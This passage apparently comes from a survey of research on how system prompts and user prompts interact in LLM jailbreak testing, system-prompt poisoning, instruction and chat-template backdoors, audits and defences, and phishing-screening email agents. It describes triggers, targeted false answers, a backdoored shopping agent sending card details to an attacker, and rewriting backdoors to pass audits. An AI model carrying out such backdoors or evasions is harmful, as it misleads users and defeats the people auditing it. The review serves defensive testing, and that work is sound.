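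Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs passed both tests, depending on the model, and no pair improved success on all three models. A combination that fails against one model can work against another, so results from one model don't reliably show which combinations can be left out when testing another.

Even these percentages are uncertain. Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's success rate from complete requests only, but used all 520 requests for the single techniques. If requests that survive two rewrites are easier or harder to jailbreak than the rest, the comparison is biased. A pair also passes the validity test with any improvement, however small. The median number of complete requests for DeepSeek was around 134. At that sample size, the standard error of a success rate can exceed 4 percentage points, so some pairs may have passed by chance.

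Both techniques in every pair changed the user prompt. The attacker could not edit the system prompt, and the researchers left the models' default settings unchanged. The study therefore provides methods for testing combinations but no evidence of how system prompts and user prompts interact. A joint test of the two wouldn't need the same completeness check on the text, because a user prompt doesn't rewrite the system prompt. A tester may still want to check that the model follows both, for example by confirming that a requested persona appears in its replies.

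### Large effects behind a small average

Gringras's experiment crossed six models, four benchmarks and four ways of running each model, and the analysis covered 60,112 replies. The simplest way was a single call with a standard system prompt. The other three used a scaffold, which is software that surrounds a model with extra prompts, calls or tools. The "ReAct" scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The "multi-agent" scaffold had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The "map-reduce" scaffold had the model split the question into parts, answer them separately and combine the answers.

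On a benchmark of 500 opinion questions, the map-reduce scaffold seemed to make almost no difference on average. These are the rates at which models resisted agreeing with the user:

| Model | Single call | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
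| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| **All five** | **33.8%** | **34.2%** | **+0.4** |

The average change of +0.4 points combines a large fall for Opus with a large rise for Llama 4. Neither is likely to be due to chance, since each change has a standard error of about 3 points or less. The average is therefore not useful to an operator using Opus. Gringras used Opus to help build the test software, which could have affected that model's results, but the other four models still differ from one another when Opus is excluded.

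The system prompt alone doesn't explain these changes. ReAct and two of the map-reduce steps added text to the benchmark's system prompt, while the critic and the step that split the question replaced it. The scaffolds also changed the number of model calls. Under map-reduce, the calls that answered the separate parts usually didn't receive the multiple-choice options. In a follow-up on bias and factual questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Gringras therefore attributes each effect to the scaffold as a whole rather than to any one component.

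A variance decomposition is another way to summarise a factorial experiment. It divides the variation in outcomes into shares for each factor and each interaction, with the rest left over as a residual:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

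Although the scaffold accounts for only 0.5% of the variation, map-reduce produced about seven more unsafe replies per hundred than a single call. The overall rates of safe replies were 75.9% for a single call, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce. As proportions, these four rates have a variance of about 0.0009. A yes-or-no outcome with a 73.7% success rate has a variance of 0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194. Dividing the first variance by the second gives about 0.4%, close to the published share.

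The share is small because most of the variation is between individual replies, and the scaffold does little to predict whether a particular reply will be safe. A scaffold can still do a lot of damage in one combination of model and benchmark. DeepSeek's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, varied by 47.5 points between scaffolds. The three-way interaction between model, scaffold and benchmark, which captures such cases, would account for only about 0.8 percentage points of the residual.

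Most of the benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness or agreement with the user. The closest to a jailbreak test is a set of 125 unsafe requests with no added jailbreaks. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of them with a single call and 83.2% under map-reduce, but this drop again reflects the whole scaffold.

A separate experiment came closer to isolating the effect of prompt wording. Gringras gave six models 300 questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark, through chains of four calls. The chains differed only in how strongly they told the model to check for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The strongest lowered accuracy for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss was on questions whose answer was in the accompanying passage, because the models more often replied that they could not tell.

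## System prompts that cause harm only for chosen questions

The strongest instructions in Gringras's bias experiment lowered scores across a whole benchmark, so any large test would have revealed their effect. A system prompt can also leave most answers unchanged and cause errors only on questions its author chose. The victim is then a user of a published assistant or a copied system prompt. Most experiments on such prompts measure wrong answers, bad links or insecure code, not the harmful content that jailbreak tests measure, so the model usually has no reason to refuse.

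### One target question

*CAIN* (Pham and Le, 2025) studies an attacker who posts a harmless-looking system prompt on a prompt-sharing site. The attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer to one question, such as whether Covid vaccines are safe, and correct answers to everything else. A user who has received many correct answers is more likely to trust the wrong one. The attacker can send messages to the model but has no access to its parameters.

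The main experiment used trivia questions and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, Pham and Le chose 100 questions that it answered correctly under a plain, handwritten system prompt, and aimed a malicious system prompt at each one. They then tested the model on 100 new paraphrases of each target question and on 1,000 other questions. The F1 score here measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer, from 0 to 100:

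| Model | Other questions: plain → malicious prompt | Target questions: plain → malicious prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.1 → 63.8 | 54.0 → 33.4 | −11 |
| Llama2-13B | 85.0 → 66.8 | 96.5 → 32.7 | −46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 64.3 → 45.2 | 99.8 → 27.5 | −53 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52.1 → 44.0 | 100.0 → 28.2 | −64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 → 50.3 | 95.5 → 34.9 | −54 |
| Pythia-12B | 54.8 → 49.1 | 100.0 → 32.3 | −62 |

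The interaction is the change on target questions minus the change on other questions, calculated from the published scores. It is large for five of the six models. The paper's abstract reports a fall of up to 40% on target questions, but the detailed results show falls of up to 72 points.

The malicious prompts also lowered every model's scores on other questions, by 18 to 19 points for Llama2-13B and Llama 3.1. Part of the fall on target questions may not be due to the attack. Pham and Le picked these questions because the model got them right under the plain prompt, so almost any change of prompt could lower the score. Removing the system prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on its target questions from 95.5 to 82.1, but the malicious prompt lowered it to 34.9, so the attack accounts for most of the fall.

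Making a model give one particular false answer was harder. Pham and Le tested this by offering models a true and a false option on subjects such as health, history and common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.0 for choosing the attacker's option under the malicious prompts. It scored 51.3 without any system prompt, which is about chance, so the prompts added roughly 22 points.

Pham and Le also tested ten target questions on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The score on the target questions fell from 99.3 to 52.4, while the score on other questions rose from 68.2 to 71.4. Ten questions is a small sample, and newer models have replaced all the ones in this study, but the result shows that the effect extends beyond small open models.

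### Rules that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off only by a particular input, called the trigger. Attackers traditionally planted backdoors by tampering with a model's training. An instruction backdoor is a rule in the system prompt of the form "if the user's message has a certain feature, give a certain reply", so it needs no training.

In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) put such rules into system prompts for classifying text. When the trigger was a particular word, GPT-4 gave the attacker's chosen label at least 96.6% of the time on all five datasets. When it was a type of sentence opening, the rate was 85.1% to 99.5%. When it was a topic, the rate was 58.5% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on texts without the trigger usually stayed close to normal. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable,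 probably because they follow instructions better.

*Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in custom GPTs. One simulated assistant corrected grammar as advertised, but returned a document containing malware when a user asked it to modify an uploaded Word file. The paper lists 26 kinds of attack involving custom GPTs and at least partly confirms 19. It shows that such assistants are possible but doesn't measure how often they work.

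More recent models are vulnerable too. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3 as coding assistants. One assistant checked code for security flaws but called flawed code safe if it contained a chosen feature. Another wrote comments for code and added a link to a fake website whenever the code used a popular web framework. Under a clean system prompt, inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's output at most 7.5% of the time. Under the backdoored prompts, the rate averaged 92.7% for the first assistant and 94.5% for the second.

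The hidden instruction can also be outside the developer's text, in the chat template that comes with many open models and joins the system and user prompts into one sequence. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates so that an ordinary phrase in the user's message, such as a request for precision, added a hidden system instruction to give subtly wrong answers. They tested 18 models in a two-by-two design with 500 questions per cell. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no phrase. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by an average of only 1.7 points, but the two together lowered it to 14.8%. The interaction is about −75 points, so tests that varied only the phrase or only the template would have missed nearly the whole effect.

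The same method worked on an agent that shops online. Fogel and colleagues asked it to buy two items from a mock shop, and the checkout form was the trigger. The agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker in all four trials that reached the form and in none of the three that did not. It also completed the purchase, so the customer would have seen nothing unusual.

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, proposed a definition that covers all these cases. Let M(s, x) be the model's reply to user prompt x under system prompt s. A system prompt s′ is poisoned if M(s′, x) ≠ M(s, x) for every x in some non-empty set X. This definition is too broad if taken literally, because a harmless change of tone would also count. But it separates whether a prompt is poisoned from how many questions are affected, since X can contain one question or nearly all of them.

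In Guo and Cai's experiments, blunt instructions, such as telling the model to raise every score, affected most user prompts. False worked examples in the system prompt mainly affected user prompts that resembled them. These examples had more effect in longer conversations, especially if the attacker could supply the first few messages. Tests that send only one message would miss this increase. Guo and Cai rated each attack as highly effective, partly effective or not effective and published no success rates, so their results don't show how large these differences are.

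### Why random questions miss the fault

Let q be the share of questions that trigger the fault. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chances multiply, so n independent random questions all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n:

| Share of questions that trigger the fault (q) | Chance that 1,000 questions all miss it | Questions needed for a 95% chance of triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 299 |
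| 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 29,956 |

If a share q of questions gets faulty answers, testers need about 3/q questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If none of 1,000 test questions gets a faulty answer, q could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 faulty answers a day on a service that receives a million questions daily.

These figures hold only if the tester recognises the fault every time a question triggers it. If the tester recognises it with probability d, the formula becomes (1 − qd)^n. With q = 0.001 and d = 0.5, a tester who asks 1,000 questions misses the fault 61% of the time instead of 37%. A low d is realistic for wrong answers, because a model that gets 85% of trivia questions right makes about 150 mistakes in 1,000 questions anyway, and one more does not stand out. Fogel and colleagues found that the false answers they induced were fluent and plausible.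 One was that Tesla's father wanted his son to become a doctor, when he actually wanted him to become a priest.

Testers also have to estimate q from the test questions, which may differ from those that users ask. Users often ask for references, for example, but a benchmark may never include such a request. In that case q is zero for the test, and no number of benchmark questions will find the fault. Attackers can exploit this by choosing triggers that suit their intended victims, as Fogel and colleagues did with the checkout form.

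Some triggers are easy to hit by chance. One of Zhang and colleagues' topic triggers covered world news, which made up a quarter of the stories in their news dataset. Twenty random stories would all miss it only 0.3% of the time. An arbitrary trigger word, however, might not appear in a million ordinary messages. Testers can therefore infer little from a test's size about its chance of finding a trigger unless they have some idea of what the trigger could be.

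### Reading the system prompt

Reading a system prompt can reveal an explicit rule, whatever the value of q. Zhang and colleagues inserted one backdoor rule into 198 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and asked language models to find it. When GPT-4 judged each prompt as a whole, it flagged 84.8% of the backdoored prompts and 25.3% of the clean ones. When it looked for suspicious conditions sentence by sentence, it flagged all the backdoored prompts and 7.7% of the clean ones.

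A 7.7% false alarm rate would flag many innocent assistants on a large platform. If 3,000 of 3 million assistants were malicious, a check with these error rates would catch all 3,000 but also flag about 231,000 innocent ones, so only about 1 in 78 flagged assistants would be malicious. Human reviewers would have to identify which ones were. The perfect detection rate also comes from an easy case, since every backdoored prompt contained the same openly worded rule.

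Chen and colleagues tested how well audits detect less obvious rules. Their auditor, GPT-5.4, caught three older types of instruction backdoor every time and missed two others in 20% of trials. An automated process then rewrote backdoors to look like normal features of an assistant, and audits missed these 60% to 100% of the time. Each of these rates comes from only five repeats. The process had also selected prompts partly for their ability to pass an audit, so the rates indicate what a determined attacker can achieve, not how well audits work on typical malicious prompts. Three published defences, tested on GPT-5.4, still missed the rewritten backdoors 40% to 80% of the time.

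Some of Pham and Le's prompts contain no rule that singles out the chosen questions. One asks only for accurate, concise answers to general questions, which gives a careful reader no reason to suspect a question about the physicist Christian Doppler's nationality. With this prompt, DeepSeek-7B called him German, although he was Austrian and the model had answered correctly with an earlier version of the prompt.

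Pham and Le measured two signals that a filter could use, but did not run a full test of any defence. Similarity in meaning between the malicious prompt and its target question averaged between 0.02 and 0.08 on two models, where identical texts would score 1, so a search for prompts that resemble sensitive questions would probably fail. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. It varied widely between malicious prompts, so a filter might catch some of them. They did not report how many it would catch, or how many ordinary prompts it would reject.

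Reading the system prompt won't reveal the instruction if it is in the chat template. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and its security scans did not flag them. Comparing a template with the model provider's official version would expose the added lines, but it would also flag templates that many companies have customised for good reasons. Human review may be more practical for templates than for system prompts, because the 1.8 million files in this format on the site contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026.

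Tao and colleagues point out that publishers can update a custom GPT after it has passed review, so an earlier finding that its instructions were harmless can become outdated. They recommend continued monitoring as well as a scan of the instructions.

### Writing questions from the prompt

If a system prompt contains a condition, a tester can write questions to test it. Chen and colleagues propose extracting every rule of the form "if the input contains X, do Y" and writing pairs of questions that differ only in whether they contain X. For the comment-writing assistant, a pair would contain two pieces of code, only one of which uses the web framework. If X repeatedly pushes the model toward unsafe behaviour, the assistant is sent to a reviewer.

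This needs far fewer questions than random sampling. If a rule works 90% of the time, there is only a 0.1% chance (0.1³) that three questions containing its trigger will all miss it. It could also reduce false alarms from reading the prompt, because a condition that looks suspicious but changes nothing important would pass. Chen and colleagues have not tested the proposal. Its weak point is the extraction step, where an auditor might mistake a disguised rule for a normal feature and leave it out. A safer version would test every condition in the prompt, including those that look innocent.

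Pham and Le's prompts contain no condition that a tester could extract and turn into questions, so one option is to guess what an attacker would care about. A tester could list 500 sensitive questions about vaccines, elections, medicines and similar subjects, and ask each one several times. This would reach the target if it is on the list, whereas 500 random questions would miss it 61% of the time with q = 0.001. The tester wouldn't need to guess the exact wording, because the attack worked on paraphrases that Pham and Le had not used to create it. But the list would miss any target that nobody thought to include.

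### Comparing answers with and without the prompt

A tester who has no reference answers can send the same question twice, once with the system prompt under review and once with a plain one for the same task. If the answers disagree on a fact, at least one is wrong. This comparison raises d, the chance of recognising a fault, but leaves q unchanged, so it works only on questions that reach the trigger. Without the trigger phrase, Fogel and colleagues' altered template produces exactly the same input as the original, so comparing answers to untriggered questions would not reveal the alteration, however many were tested.

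Harmless system prompts change answers too. On Pham and Le's ordinary questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.3 with no system prompt and 56.7 with the plain handwritten one. A tester who flagged every disagreement would therefore flag almost every assistant. A better signal is a disagreement that persists across many paraphrases of one question but is absent from similar questions. Checking for this means repeating a two-by-two test for each suspicious question, which takes many more queries than a single pass.

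Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. Llama2-13B's exact matches on ordinary questions fell from 82.6% to 57.1% under the malicious prompts, a drop that a test of 100 questions would normally detect. The tester would learn that the system prompt was bad, but not which question it targeted. In Chen and colleagues' study, a customer choosing on accuracy would have picked a backdoored assistant, since these classified ordinary code correctly 57.6% of the time on average, against 46.3% for assistants with a generic clean prompt.

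Platforms and developers can run these comparisons, but the user of a published assistant usually can't. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a line to each user message that told the model to ignore special instructions. This lowered the attack's success rate in most cases, but when the attack used a trigger word on GPT-3.5, the rate fell only from 99.8% to 98.5%. Guo and Cai found that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not protect DeepSeek-V3 from faulty logic in the system prompt. When comparing decimals, the model recovered only when the user spelled out the correct steps, which a user who needed the answer might not know. A more practical check is to ask the same question of a second assistant with a different system prompt, but this helps only users who already suspect that the answer matters enough to check.

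## When a protective system prompt helps and when it fails

Developers also use system prompts to make models safer, for example by telling a model to refuse harmful requests or to watch for fraud. People who test these defences often report a single figure, such as a fall in the attack success rate from 90% to 64%. That figure holds for the user prompts in the test, but with other user prompts the same defence can work much better, hardly work at all, or make the model less safe. This happens because the effects of the system prompt and the user prompt are not always additive.

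### With and without a safety prompt

Early jailbreak studies differed in whether they gave the target model a safety prompt. *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024) listed the test conditions for nine published attacks. Three were tested with a safety prompt and one without, while practice varied for the other five. Removing a safety prompt can by itself make a model easier to jailbreak, so a success rate measured without one partly reflects the missing prompt.

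To measure the difference, Xu and colleagues ran two automated attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, on five small open models. These are the attack success rates without and with a safety prompt:

| Model | AutoDAN: without → with | PAIR: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% → 0% | 8% → 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% → 64% | 68% → 32% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 88% → 60% | 42% → 26% |
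| Mistral-7B | 90% → 82% | 88% → 60% |

The safety prompt lowered all ten attack success rates, but by very different amounts. On Mistral-7B, it lowered AutoDAN's rate by 8 points and PAIR's by 28. That 20-point difference could be partly chance. Every rate is a multiple of 2, which suggests that each was measured on 50 requests, and with that sample size the difference would have a standard error of about 11 points.

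A second experiment gives stronger evidence. It tested a defence called Self-Reminder, which adds a reminder about safe answers to the prompt, on Vicuna-13B with seven attacks and two sets of harmful requests:

| Attack | AdvBench: without → with | MaliciousInstruct: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 44% → 10% | 45% → 12% |
| AutoDAN | 92% → 60% | 88% → 48% |
| TAP | 32% → 12% | 38% → 31% |
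| AmpleGCG | 18% → 8% | 12% → 6% |
| PAIR | 36% → 32% | 41% → 31% |
| GPTFuzzer | 92% → 88% | 93% → 79% |
| GCG | 14% → 20% | 4% → 10% |

The reminder prevented about three quarters of AdvPrompter's successes on both sets of requests, but only 4% of GPTFuzzer's on one set and 15% on the other. A developer who tested the reminder against only one of these attacks would misjudge how well it works against the other. GCG succeeded slightly more often with the reminder, though the increase is small enough to be due to chance.

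Another defence in the study, RPO, adds protective text found by an automated search. It helped against one attack but made another more successful. On Llama-2-7B, RPO cut AmpleGCG's success rate from 50% to 10% on AdvBench and from 37% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. But with RPO, AutoDAN's success rate rose from 32% to 54% on AdvBench and from 19% to 59% on MaliciousInstruct.

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that safety prompts had large effects on small open models. They sent each model 520 harmful requests in six jailbreak versions. A system prompt describing a safe and harmless assistant raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe replies from 75.6% to 98.8%. With the model's reasoning mode on, the share rose from 52.0% to 90.8%.

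These figures pool the six jailbreaks, which hides differences between them. For Pangu-Embedded-7B, a small Huawei model, the pooled share of safe replies rose by 10.6 points. But without any defence, the model already answered safely 98.5% of the time when the request came as a poem, so a defence could add at most 1.5 points there, compared with 36.9 points against the most effective jailbreak.

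### Security wording in both prompts

The user prompt can also contain the developer's wording, such as a short template that encloses each message an email agent receives and asks what to do with it. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, studied agents that read incoming email and decide, without human review, whether to follow the links. The system prompt held the agent's standing instructions, and the user prompt held the email and the question about it.

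The test used 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. The phishing emails contained real malicious links from public lists, but a language model wrote the text around them. Litvak ran 11 models with 10 prompt strategies on all 2,000 emails, for 220,000 judgments. The study measured the shares of phishing and legitimate emails that an agent blocked. Neither is a jailbreak attack success rate, because the agent's task was to recognise harm, not to refuse a harmful request.

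Six of the strategies ranged from cautious to permissive. Averaged over the models, agents using the most cautious strategy let through 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones. With a strategy that stressed efficiency, they let through 55% of phishing emails and blocked 26% of legitimate ones. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails with one strategy and 97% with another.

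Litvak attributes that range entirely to the system prompt, which goes too far, because the strategies changed the user prompt as well. The cautious strategy's user prompt asked whether the email could be phishing, while the efficiency strategy's user prompt told the agent to handle it efficiently. To separate the two layers, Litvak ran a two-by-two test on two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash caught these shares of the phishing emails:

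| | Neutral user prompt | Security wording in user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral system prompt** | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| **Security wording in system prompt** | 98.5% | 85.7% |

Security wording in the user prompt raised detection by 14.6 points under the neutral system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 points under the protective one. The interaction, calculated as in the earlier two-by-two tests, is −27.4 points.

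The interaction is negative partly because detection can't exceed 100%. The additive prediction for the bottom-right cell is 113.1%, so even perfect detection would have given an interaction of −13.1 points. But this ceiling can't explain why detection fell when the agent received a second security instruction. The interaction is also strongly negative in log-odds, at about −3.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. The user wording raised its detection from 45.1% to 71.1% under the neutral system prompt but lowered it from 97.8% to 93.1% under the protective one, an interaction of −30.7 points.

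On Gemini 3 Flash, the user wording had two large effects, a gain and a loss, which nearly cancel when averaged, giving a main effect of +0.9 points. The system prompt's main effect was +32.0 points, and Litvak concludes that it mattered about 36 times as much as the user wording. That ratio is misleading because the average hides how much the user wording changed the results.

It is less clear whether the drop to 85.7% made the agent worse overall, because the two-by-two test results don't include how many legitimate emails each version blocked. An agent that blocked every email would catch all the phishing. The additional wording may have made Gemini more selective. In later development work on Gemini models, Litvak paired the protective system prompt with a third, more balanced user wording. That pair caught about 80% of the phishing but blocked only 9% of the legitimate email.

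Litvak does not explain the reversal. Perhaps the model weighed the evidence in each email when asked directly about phishing, but followed the system prompt's general advice to be cautious when the question was neutral. Testing this would require the missing false-positive rates and several wordings of each prompt.

### A rule that attackers can satisfy

General instructions to be cautious led the agent to block too much legitimate email, so Litvak tried a more specific instruction. Phishing emails often come from an address at one internet domain and link to another. Litvak used the new system prompt to tell the agent to base its decision primarily on whether the two domains matched. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones. Under the six earlier strategies, it had caught an average of 32.8% and blocked an average of 15.1%.

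An attacker can defeat the rule by registering a domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link. In the test set, 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails did this. Averaged over the 11 models, agents caught these shares:

| Prompt strategy | Other phishing | Phishing with matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Domain rule | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| General security warning | 93.1% | 96.6% |

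Compared with minimal instructions, the domain rule raised detection by 29.7 points on common phishing but lowered it by 38.1 points on emails with matching domains, an interaction of −67.8 points. The general warning avoided this weakness, but it belongs to the cautious strategy that blocked 57% of legitimate email.

The problem barely shows in the overall detection rate. GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1% of the phishing emails with matching domains and 98.7% of the rest. Because emails with matching domains made up only 7.3% of the phishing, the overall rate was still 93.7%. An attacker who knew the rule could send only emails with matching domains, and the agent would then catch fewer than one in three.

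The size of the drop varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 65.4% on the other phishing emails to 6.8% on those with matching domains, while Qwen3 235B's fell from 97.1% to 94.5%, a difference that chance could explain. There were only 73 emails with matching domains, so each model's rate on them is uncertain by 10 to 12 points. That is too imprecise to rank models with similar rates, though the largest drops are clear.

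The agents' written reasons suggest that they failed by following the rule. In one case, Grok wrote that a link's path was unusual but that this did not override the matching domains. Litvak searched 281 of the longer replies that wrongly approved an email and reports that 98% cited the match as evidence of legitimacy. That figure is probably too high, because the search terms included general phrases such as "no red flags" and the breakdown gives only 65% for replies that cited domain consistency. Written reasons also don't always reveal what caused an answer.

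These emails need not conflict with the system prompt. Instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches models to put the system prompt first, would therefore not solve the problem and could make it worse, because the agent goes wrong by obeying a system prompt that makes a false assumption. Litvak thinks Qwen resisted because it kept checking other signs despite being told to rely mainly on the domains.

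Litvak also argues that a narrow rule can keep a capable model from using its broader judgment. The domain rule lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's phishing detection from an average of 94.6% under the earlier strategies to 75.4%. But the share of legitimate emails that Haiku blocked also fell, from 81.2% to about 2.6%, so much of the drop in detection may have occurred because Haiku no longer blocked nearly everything.

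### The cost in legitimate email

The domain rule's low false-positive rate also depended on the test emails. The sender and link domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate ones, but real colleagues often send links to shared documents, video meetings and other outside services. Litvak wrote 100 more legitimate emails with mismatched domains, and GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them. Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%, although it had blocked only 1.1% of the original legitimate emails.

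If a fifth of a company's legitimate email links to another domain, these rates imply that GPT-4o-mini would block about 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 3.8 = 17% of all its legitimate email. A test using only email with matching domains would show a rate of just 3.8%.

Litvak then added an exception to the rule. The new system prompt warned that attackers can register matching domains and allowed the agent to block an email that looked suspicious for other reasons. Detection of matching-domain phishing improved on ten of the 11 models, but at very different costs:

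| Model | Matching-domain phishing caught: rule → rule with exception | Legitimate email blocked with exception |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.8% → 57.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1% → 76.7% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.2% → 84.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.9% → 98.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94.5% → 91.8% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% → 95.9% | 67.6% |

GPT-4o-mini applied the exception narrowly, while Haiku treated most email as suspicious. Developers therefore need to retest a system prompt that works on one model before using it with another.

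Even GPT-4o-mini's 8.2% false positive rate could be too high for daily use. Half of the test emails were phishing, but the share in a normal inbox is far lower. If 10 in 1,000 emails were phishing, this agent would catch nine or ten of them but also block about 81 legitimate messages.

Litvak argues that no system prompt can close the remaining gap, because the text of an email doesn't reveal who owns a domain or how recently they registered it. This is a good reason to give agents tools that look up such facts. Litvak's supporting experiment is weaker, because it used ten phishing emails that had already got past three models with the exception in place, so a high failure rate was likely. When Litvak tested them again with the same prompt, two models let nine through and the third let seven through.

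The study has one author, and no other team has repeated it. All the emails are synthetic, and Gemini 3 Flash, one of the tested models, wrote the phishing ones. The agents could not see whether the sender had passed the usual authentication checks or had emailed before. The two-by-two test used two models and one security wording per layer. The failure of the domain rule is the most credible result because it has a simple cause and appeared across several companies' models. The percentages could be quite different in a real inbox.

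More recent agents also do well on familiar phishing but badly on some other kinds. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six agents the same inbox instruction. All six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, caught every phishing email from public collections. When the researchers adapted the emails to each agent, four did much worse, while the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little.

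Another set of adapted emails, written for use against any agent, produced similar failures. GPT-5.4 caught only 25% of them, but it caught them all after the researchers rewrote them to rely on authority and urgency. The published rates suggest that each test used only about 12 phishing emails, so the figures are rough. Tan and colleagues also kept the inbox instruction fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether a different instruction would have protected the weaker agents.

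### Examples between the system prompt and the request

Developers often show a model a few sample exchanges before the real request, a method called few-shot prompting. Wang and colleagues tested how such examples affect two kinds of protective system prompt. The role-based prompt told the model that it was a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, while the task-based prompt told it that its task was to give helpful, accurate and safe replies. Both also told it to refuse harmful requests.

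After the system prompt came either no examples or three. The examples were ordinary questions with answers, such as the capital of France, or harmful requests with refusals. The jailbreak came last. A separate model judged whether each reply was safe, giving these rates on AdvBench:

| Model | Role prompt | Role + ordinary | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + ordinary | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
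| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

The largest change was on Qwen-7B, where three harmless question-and-answer examples lowered safety by 21.2 points under the task prompt but slightly raised it under the role prompt. A developer who tested the examples with only one of these prompts would misjudge their effect under the other.

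Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. They report average gains for role prompts of 2.0 points with ordinary examples and 2.2 with refusals, and average losses for task prompts of 6.6 and 8.7 points, respectively. The gains and losses aren't comparable because only the losses include the reasoning model. The 2.0 figure also appears to leave out Llama's small loss, since the average over all four non-reasoning models is 1.4.

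Over all five models, the average effect on the role prompt was +0.1 points with ordinary examples and −0.9 with refusals. The losses for the task prompt don't depend on this choice. Without the reasoning model, they average 7.0 points with ordinary examples and 6.9 with refusals.

The claim of opposite effects is even weaker across all four of the study's datasets. The average change with the role prompt was −0.6 points for ordinary examples and −0.9 for refusals, compared with −3.0 and −4.0 with the task prompt. All four averages are negative, and each is smaller in magnitude than its standard deviation. Examples also did not always reduce safety under the task prompt. Qwen3-8B became safer with ordinary examples on AdvBench, and its safety rate on HarmBench rose from 84.8% to 93.2% when examples followed the task prompt.

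The explanation in the paper has two parts. Examples of a well-behaved assistant may reinforce the role in the system prompt, and any examples may draw attention away from a task instruction. For the second part, Wang and colleagues estimate that attention to the instruction shrinks roughly in proportion to:

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

L₀ is the length of the instruction and L_F is the length of the examples. If the instruction has 40 tokens and the examples have 120, attention to the instruction falls to about a quarter of its original level.

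However, the formula doesn't explain the difference between the two prompts, because it applies equally to a role instruction of similar length in the same position. It also predicts that longer examples do more damage. Wang and colleagues describe the refusals as longer, but the ordinary examples did more damage under the task prompt on Qwen-7B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers did not measure attention, and they call their explanations hypotheses. They also tested only one wording of each prompt, so the difference may come more from those wordings than from roles and tasks in general.

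If the effect is real, it could matter outside few-shot prompting, because an ordinary conversation also places questions and answers between the system prompt and the latest request. A task-based defence that passes a single-message test might therefore weaken as the conversation continues. Three examples are too few to show whether the effect grows with length, or how quickly.

### Attackers who anticipate the defence

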